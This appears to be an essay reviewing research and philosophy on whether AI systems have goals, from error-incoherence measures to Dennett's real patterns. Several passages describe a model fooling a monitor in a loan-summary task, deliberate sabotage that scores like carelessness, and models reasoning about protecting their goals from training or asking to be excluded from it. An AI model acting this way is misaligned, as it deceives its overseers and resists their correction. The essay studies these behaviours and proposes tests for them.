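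The Anthropic hot mess paper found that the more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Longer reasoning often means a harder question, so the paper also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Variance made up a larger share of the error in the long attempts, though accuracy was similar. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that this pattern could come from the questions rather than the model, because a short argument may make only one or two options look plausible, while a long one can make a case for several.

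The effect of model size was mixed. Among Qwen3 models answering general knowledge questions, the share of error from variance fell with size on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, where the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As these networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues suggest that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

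Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper concludes that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, their failures are more likely to be inconsistent than to serve a stable goal. RobertM disputes this in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. A rock, or a broken model that gives the same answer to everything, counts as perfectly coherent by the paper's measure. A model that rarely makes mistakes can count as very incoherent if those mistakes vary, as in the last row of the table. RobertM also points out that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability rather than from pursuing a different goal.

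A co-author of the paper agreed with some of the criticism in the comments and said "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. The current version of the paper calls the measure *error-incoherence*.

RobertM's objection is right about goals. Hägele and colleagues consider only the goal the task sets, and they don't propose any other goal that the errors might serve. A model that always answers B may simply have learned a false fact. A model that deliberately sabotaged one attempt in ten would get the same score as one that carelessly made the same mistake just as often. To detect a wrong goal, we would have to name it and see whether it predicts which attempts fail, and how.

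The measure also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers and treated the average as a single answer. The variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, as theory predicts, while the bias stayed the same. So the same weights look much more consistent inside a larger system that averages 32 answers than when we take one answer at a time. They note that an agent often can't use this remedy, because it can't undo an action in the world and try again.

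A commenter on RobertM's essay added that a system can become more capable while its parts fit together less well. Someone who memorises theorems from a textbook can solve more problems than before, but the new knowledge has few connections to what they already know. A system can therefore make scattered errors even as it becomes more capable, so those errors are little reason to worry less about what it might do.

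### Why it is hard to say what a model wants

Smith and colleagues explain the difficulty in terms of what a system believes, wants and does. When we know two of these, we can often infer the third. If a dog waits until its owner leaves the room before taking a sandwich, we can infer that it expects the owner to stop it, because we know that dogs want food. Most animals' wants are fairly easy to guess, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations. But we know neither what a language model wants nor what it believes, and many combinations of the two would explain the same behaviour.

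Smith and colleagues compare the claim that every model wants to do well in training to the claim that every animal wants to spread its genes. Such a claim may describe the process that shaped the system, but we wouldn't expect the animal to think about spreading its genes.

A model's beliefs are hard to establish because they change with the prompt. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see certain system prompts in real use. Nearly all the models rated most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real users, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. The question itself may have made the models suspicious. If a model lies in a scenario it takes for a test or a story, we can't conclude that it would lie to a real person.

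A language model's actions are weaker evidence of its goals than an animal's are. When a man says he has no money and then buys a car, we believe the purchase over the statement. A model that can only produce text may contradict itself, but we have no other behavior to check its statements against. Models that use tools give us better evidence, because what they do with the tools can conflict with what they say.

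A strategy can look like a habit even when we can observe a model's actions. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model began to describe applicants of other nationalities in more critical language. It may have been trying to fool the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people. To find out, we could tell it that the monitor no longer exists and reward open mentions of nationality. A model with a strategy might go back to mentioning nationality at once, whereas one with a habit would need more training to do so.

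Details of a model's behavior can count against a goal that otherwise seems to fit. In another test, the user says that a correct answer will help him build a biological weapon, and asks for only a single letter. Google's Gemma 3 often gave the wrong letter, as it might if its goal were to mislead him, but it frequently went on to explain that it had chosen the wrong answer deliberately. Smith and colleagues think this behavior probably came from a conflict between refusing the request and obeying the instruction to give a letter. They add that the model might have had the goal of deceiving him but been unable to conceal it.

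If a probe finds no goal inside a model, that is weak evidence that the model has none. A machine that stores its answers in a table, like Block's, would have no internal sign of a goal for a probe to find. More realistically, a chess program that searches through possible moves may often attack by moving one piece out of another's way. An opponent can learn to expect this, even though no part of the program has to represent that kind of attack.

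### Models that reason about their own training

In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, published by Apollo Research in October 2026, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions would affect later models. For example, it considered that if it misbehaved now, training might reinforce the misbehaviour and make it more likely in future. They noticed this while reading transcripts from standard tests, which didn't mention training, and nobody had tried to make the model think about it.

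They call this *update-aware reasoning*. It matters because a model with goals its developers don't want could use it to behave well during training so that its goals aren't changed, then pursue them later. In these transcripts, GLM-5.3 seemed to think the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers intended.

OpenAI has described similar reasoning in one of its internal models. The model sometimes avoided behaviour that training might reinforce, and its output sometimes included requests to be excluded from training. At other times its reasoning mentioned what training might reinforce, but it went ahead with the behaviour anyway.

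Taken at face value, this is what we would expect from a system that wants to keep its goals, but there is a good rival description. From reading many transcripts, Højmark and Newman guess that the reasoning developed from *metagaming*, meaning reasoning about how a task is set up and graded, and from seeking reward during training. A model that has learned to consider what the grader will reward might go on to consider how the reward will change it, without having any particular goal to protect. OpenAI found that by the end of one training process, a model's metagaming was so elaborate that researchers had difficulty telling whether the model thought it was being tested. A third possibility is that the model is imitating what people have written about AI training.

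These episodes would be much better evidence of a stable goal if they passed the following tests.

1. **We can name the goal.** "It protects its values" is too loose, because we could apply it to whatever the model defended in each transcript. "It protects its honesty" is specific enough to be wrong.
2. **The goal is the same in different transcripts.** We should count how often the reasoning occurs in a whole set of transcripts, including those where the model protects something else or nothing. If it protects honesty in one and obedience in the next, at the expense of honesty, then neither is its stable goal.
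3. **The reasoning affects what the model does.** We can remove the passage about training, let the model continue and see whether it acts differently. If it would have behaved well anyway, the passage may only be commentary.
4. **The behaviour changes when the effects of training change.** Suppose we convince the model that training will weaken whatever it does in this episode. A model that wants future models to be honest would now have a reason to lie, much as a thermostat with a real goal would have to respond differently to a reversed heater. A model that refuses to lie here may still value honesty, but we would explain its refusal better as a rule about its own conduct than as a plan to shape future models.
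5. **It gives up reward for the goal.** Reward-seeking and goal-protection predict the same behaviour whenever protecting the goal also earns reward. We need cases where the model has to choose, and where we have checked that it knows which action the grader prefers.
6. **It survives a change of instructions and character.** If the reasoning disappears under a different system prompt, the goal belongs at most to the model with the original one.

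GLM-5.3 partly meets the last test, since its reasoning appeared in tests that didn't ask for it. The fourth test is the hardest to run, because a model that suspects it is being tested may not believe what we tell it about training. We would need separate evidence that it believed us, such as the model acting on the same information in an unrelated task where it has nothing to protect.

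## Whether the verdict depends on who is describing

Every test so far relies on someone's choices about which outcomes to list, where to draw the system's boundary, which rival descriptions to compare and which circumstances to try. If two careful people disagree about whether a robot has goals, one of them may be wrong about the robot. Or the verdict may depend partly on who is judging, as it does when someone calls a film boring.

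### Patterns that are there for anyone to find

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, asks when a pattern is really present in data. His example is a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, so the picture looks like a bar code, but random noise has changed some of the dots.

Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there is little noise, it takes fewer bits to say "bars ten dots wide" and list the exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the raw list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The saving shrinks as the noise increases (these figures leave out the few bits needed to describe the bars):

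| Dots changed by noise | Bits needed to record the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

When noise has changed half the dots, describing the picture as bars plus exceptions is no shorter than listing every dot. By Dennett's standard, the pattern is gone, even though the same program printed the picture.

Eyesight affects whether anyone notices the bars. If we wrote out the same dots as a string of letters and digits, most people would see no pattern, but the shorter description would still exist. A bar code has no goal, so to apply this standard to goals we still need to compare descriptions that mention goals with descriptions that don't.

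### Martians who only need physics

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to Dennett's view by imagining Martians so good at physics that they can predict everything people do by following the particles. They would not need to mention our beliefs and desires, just as an engineer does not need to mention a thermostat's. If having goals just means that somebody finds it useful to say so, we would have goals when we describe ourselves but not when the Martians describe us.

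Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict every movement of his fingers as he dials. The market would have responded in the same way if he had used different fingers or different words, or if somebody else had placed the order. To see the pattern, the Martians would have to recognize that all of these count as the same action.

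He also imagines a prediction contest between a human and a Martian. A woman answers the phone and says, "You're coming home early? And bringing the boss to dinner? Pick up a bottle of wine." The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but has to calculate the whole journey, including the braking that prevents a collision at a junction five miles away. The human knew nothing about the junction, so her success would look like magic to the Martian.

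The Martians could find the pattern by calculating what would have happened if the broker had used other fingers, though they wouldn't need it to predict anything. The example therefore shows that the pattern exists, but not that everyone has to use it. In Dennett's view, we are free to decide whether to treat something as having goals, but how well doing so works is an objective fact.

### When two good descriptions disagree

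Even if the patterns are objective, the describer can still have a choice. Dennett imagines Brown and Jones, who each have an account of what Ella believes and wants. Both accounts predict her behavior well, and both men expect some errors, but their predictions sometimes conflict, even about whether she will kill herself. If each man is right in some of these disagreements, and neither can find a pattern in the results that would improve his account, Dennett thinks that no deeper fact makes one account the true one and that the choice is "up to the observer".

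The philosopher Donald Davidson compared such rival accounts to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Dennett rejects the comparison because switching between the two scales never changes a prediction.

However, an observer can use both Brown's account and Jones's. Suppose each is right on 90% of 1,000 equally balanced yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. They will agree on about 820 questions, and on those they will be right almost 99% of the time. Recording Ella's behaviour takes about 469 bits with either account alone and 258 with both, so the second account is worth keeping if it takes fewer than 211 bits to state. We can then be confident about the goals on which the accounts agree and say that the others are unsettled.

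The describer also has less freedom with complicated systems than with simple ones. Dennett points out that we could connect a thermostat's control mechanism to a water tank or a train, and it would regulate the water level or the speed instead. Little about the mechanism ties it to temperature. If we give the thermostat an eye that recognises shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer, it would work in far fewer other places. Dennett borrows a comparison with codebreaking from the computer scientist John McCarthy. The longer a coded message is, the less likely it is to have two unrelated solutions.

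### Cheese, or this particular cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measurement only shows how well a formal model fits a system. They criticise both behavioural measures and attempts to find goals inside a system.

Rajcic and Søgaard's first examples test MacDermott and colleagues' score. A stone that "craves" cheese can't move, so anything it does is the best it can do. A mouse near a black hole ends up inside it whichever way it turns. In both cases, random behaviour looks the same as perfect pursuit of the goal. The score is zero when a system's choices can't affect the goal, but Rajcic and Søgaard note that zero is then the highest score any behaviour could get, so we can't infer from it what the mouse wants. They regard such problems as technical and fairly easy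 to fix.

A harder problem is how to tell a goal from a more detailed version of it. If we describe a goal by a list of conditions p₁, …, pₙ, someone can always add another, pₙ₊₁. For example, the mouse might want any cheese, only this particular piece, or only cheese it can eat today. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that we can separate such goals in general without precise definitions, which would be impractical outside toy examples.

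We can separate some rival descriptions by experiment. Suppose the only cheese a mouse has encountered is cheddar, so "it wants cheese" and "it wants cheddar" fit its behavior equally well. We put brie in one arm of a maze and nothing in the other, and the mouse goes to the brie in 18 of 20 trials. If it wanted only cheddar, it would have no reason to prefer either arm, and recording its choices would take 20 bits. If we expect it to choose the arm with cheese of any kind 90% of the time, the same record takes about 9.4 bits, so the wider goal is better by more than 10 bits.

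There will always be another detail that we haven't tested. A ruler marked in millimetres also leaves many exact lengths possible, but we don't conclude that length depends on who measures it. We report the length to the nearest millimetre. Similarly, we can report that the mouse wants cheese, say that we tried cheddar and brie, and leave open whether it would accept cream cheese.

Their next argument concerns two mice that can watch each other. If one walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on how the other decides, so the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. This is a good reason to distrust simple scores when several agents interact, but it doesn't show that the verdict depends on the observer. The weather is also hard to calculate, and it doesn't depend on who is forecasting it.

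Rajcic and Søgaard point out that two systems may pursue the same goal using quite different internal mechanisms. A mouse may even find cheese by looking for yellow things, with nothing in its head that stands for cheese. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. Probes trained to identify a network's task from its weights did no better than chance.

They grant that the probes' limitations might explain this, but suspect that the weights don't encode goals in any recognisable form. However, we could presumably tell the networks apart by giving them examples from both tasks and seeing which they sorted correctly. The experiment therefore shows that raw weights can be hard to read, but it doesn't show that there is no fact about what a network has learned to do.

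Rajcic and Søgaard accept that these measures can be useful if people state the assumptions behind them. They recommend also watching how behaviour develops in realistic simulations with several agents.

### Four choices behind the word "agent"

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They start from a common definition that requires an agent to meet four conditions, and argue that we can't check any of the four without first making a choice. They call the four choices together a *reference frame*.

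| Condition | What we have to choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It is separate from its surroundings | A boundary | A person holding a stick, with or without the stick |
| It is the source of its own actions | The variables in our causal model | A bird flapping its wings, or a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over |
| It has a goal | A rule for which goals count as meaningful | A rock that "wants" to convince everyone it is a rock |
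| It adapts | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed rule that responds differently to different inputs |

The last choice can change the verdict on a thermostat. If any change in output counts as adapting, a thermostat adapts whenever it switches the heating on, but if only a change in its rule counts, it never adapts. Since an agent has to meet all four conditions, Abel and colleagues conclude that we can only call something an agent relative to a frame. They call the choice of frame "arbitrary", though they offer a philosophical argument rather than a formal proof.

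Abel and colleagues are right that a verdict is incomplete until we state the choices behind it, but it doesn't follow that every choice is equally good. If someone counts every goal as meaningful, they can call a rock an agent, but we can object that their rule excludes nothing. If someone treats a thermostat in Oslo and a rock in Lima as one system, we can show that describing them together takes no fewer bits than describing them separately. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that predictive or explanatory power might guide the choice, in which case it wouldn't be arbitrary.

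Their argument also shows less about individual cases than its conclusion suggests. They point to systems, such as the thermostat, for which two plausible frames give opposite verdicts. But a cat that hunts, finds another route when blocked and stops when it is full may count as an agent in every frame we could defend. To find out how much a verdict depends on the frame, we have to change the frame and see whether the verdict changes.

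### Goals as states inside the system

A different tradition holds that a system has a goal only if something inside it represents the goal. Whether a system has a goal is then a fact about the system, like whether a person has a virus. Observers can guess well or badly, but the answer doesn't depend on what they find convenient.

Verschure, Pennartz and Pezzulo (2014), in *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice*, state that an action is goal-directed only if the agent knows what its actions bring about and selects and regulates them using an internal representation of the outcome it wants. They describe an experiment in which a rat learns to press a lever for food and is then given the same food together with something that makes it feel sick. When it returns to the lever, the rat should keep pressing if it presses from habit, but should stop if it is pursuing the food,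 as rats are able to do.

Views of this kind are common in philosophy too. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote an estimate that most contemporary philosophers of mind accept some representational view of belief. They also describe artificial agents that keep their goals in a text file. One such agent, in a simulated town, had a note about planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like and used their suggestions.

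That note is a good candidate for an internal goal, but only because the program uses it. If no part of the program read the note, it would have no influence. We could test its role by replacing "party" with "chess tournament" and seeing whether the invitations change. The result would be evidence about the agent that doesn't depend on how anyone prefers to describe it.

Abel, the lead author of the argument about frames, and Ho suggest a further test in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026). They treat goals as representations that control behaviour and can combine with one another. Suppose a rat sometimes wants a large cheese and a small blue one on one side, and at other times wants the large cheese and a small pink one on the other side. Now suppose it has both goals at once. If it averaged its two usual routes, it might walk straight to the large cheese and miss both small ones.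 If it combined the goals first, it would plan a route that collected all three. A system that does this the first time it has both goals is probably not just blending old habits.

Even so, a system can behave as if it had a goal without containing a statement of that goal, just as a bird's wing follows the principles of aerodynamics without containing any equations. Dennett therefore separates two claims. The first is that people's behaviour has a pattern that we can describe by mentioning goals, which he thinks is beyond doubt. The second is that a similar pattern in the brain produces the pattern in behaviour. He expects some version of the second to prove correct, because a brain of limited size copes with so many new situations that it probably reuses representations, much as a language reuses words. But doubting the second claim gives no reason to doubt the first.

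A judge should likewise report the two results separately, since a machine like Block's could show the first pattern without the second.

### How much a change of language can matter

Dennett's standard compares the lengths of descriptions, which depend on the language used. The *invariance theorem* limits this dependence. Let K₁(x) and K₂(x) be the lengths in bits of the shortest descriptions of x in two languages, each able to express any computation. Then |K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c for every x, where the constant c depends on the two languages but not on x.

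To prove this, we write a program in the first language that translates the second. If we put the translator in front of a description in the second language, we get a description in the first, so K₁(x) is at most K₂(x) plus the length of the translator. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer translator.

Suppose c is 100 bits, and an animal's goal description is 900 bits shorter than the best rival. Changing languages could add up to 100 bits to the goal description and take up to 100 from the rival, so the goal description would still be at least 700 bits shorter. If it were only 50 bits shorter to begin with, the same change could make it 150 bits longer than the rival.

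More evidence can overcome this difference if the two descriptions make different predictions. The language affects how many bits we need to state a description, but not the probabilities the description assigns to the system's choices. If the goal description saves half a bit per decision, it saves 200 bits after 400 decisions, which offsets the largest disadvantage the change of language could give it.

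Someone could still invent a language to make a rock look purposeful. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to list the rock's tiny movements over a year, and the new language has a symbol, "z", for the whole list. "It wants z" is then a very short description. But a translator into an ordinary language has to contain the 1,000 bits that z stands for, so the complexity has moved from the description into the translator. Dennett makes a similar point about calling one of his noisy pictures "F". One letter seems much shorter than 900 bits, but if we want a name for every possible picture of 900 dots, some of the names will need 900 bits.

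We can expose this trick by asking for the translator and counting its length. It also helps to choose the language before watching the system. We have to measure the translator in some language too, and someone could rig that one, so the theorem doesn't give us a neutral language. It does mean that the describer has to put the complexity somewhere we can look for it.

Millhouse (2021) proposes the related standard that a short program should be able to interpret the physical system as having the pattern. Putnam's rock would do badly by this standard because his scheme needs a new entry for each physical state the rock passes through. For a heating system, we can use one short rule to identify which sensor readings count as "too cold", however long we watch.

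Despite the theorem, some quantities calculated from description lengths still depend heavily on the choice of language. For example, that choice can decide a policy's score on the intelligence measure that Leike and Hutter studied, and they call the measure "entirely subjective".

### Relative without being arbitrary

Davidson's comparison with temperature does work for the numbers in a utility function. We can multiply them all by the same positive number, or add the same amount to each, without changing any preference. Abel and Ho say that two utility functions that differ only in these ways mean the same thing. We convert Celsius to Fahrenheit in the same way, by multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32.

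| | Nothing | Dry food | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| First utility function | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second utility function | 10 | 12 | 18 |

According to both functions, a cat should be indifferent between dry food and a one-in-four chance of fish. The first gives 0.25 × 4 = 1, and the second gives 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 18 = 12. The second doesn't imply that fish is one and a half times as good as dry food, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. (In Fahrenheit, those temperatures are 68 and 50.)

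Measuring temperature also involves choices besides the scale. "How warm is the house?" has no exact answer until we say which room we mean and whether we want the current temperature or the daily average. Once we have decided, we can't choose the reading. Similarly, we have to choose a boundary and a list of outcomes before we can judge whether something has a goal, but we can't then choose the verdict.

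A gerrymandered boundary or list of outcomes is chosen to produce a particular verdict about a system's goals. This is as arbitrary as carrying a thermometer around a house until it shows 20 degrees and then announcing that the house is at 20 degrees.

When two people disagree about a goal, they should first check whether they are describing the same system and the same outcomes. If one says that a firm wants profit and the other says that its sales department wants revenue, they may both be right, because they are describing different systems. If the system and outcomes are the same, they can look for a situation in which their descriptions predict different behaviour.

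Sometimes two descriptions predict the same behavior in every situation, as with the cat that wants mice and its mirror image that hates them. Comparing these descriptions to temperature scales fails because 0°C and 32°F are the same temperature, but the two descriptions differ on whether catching a mouse gives the cat what it wants.
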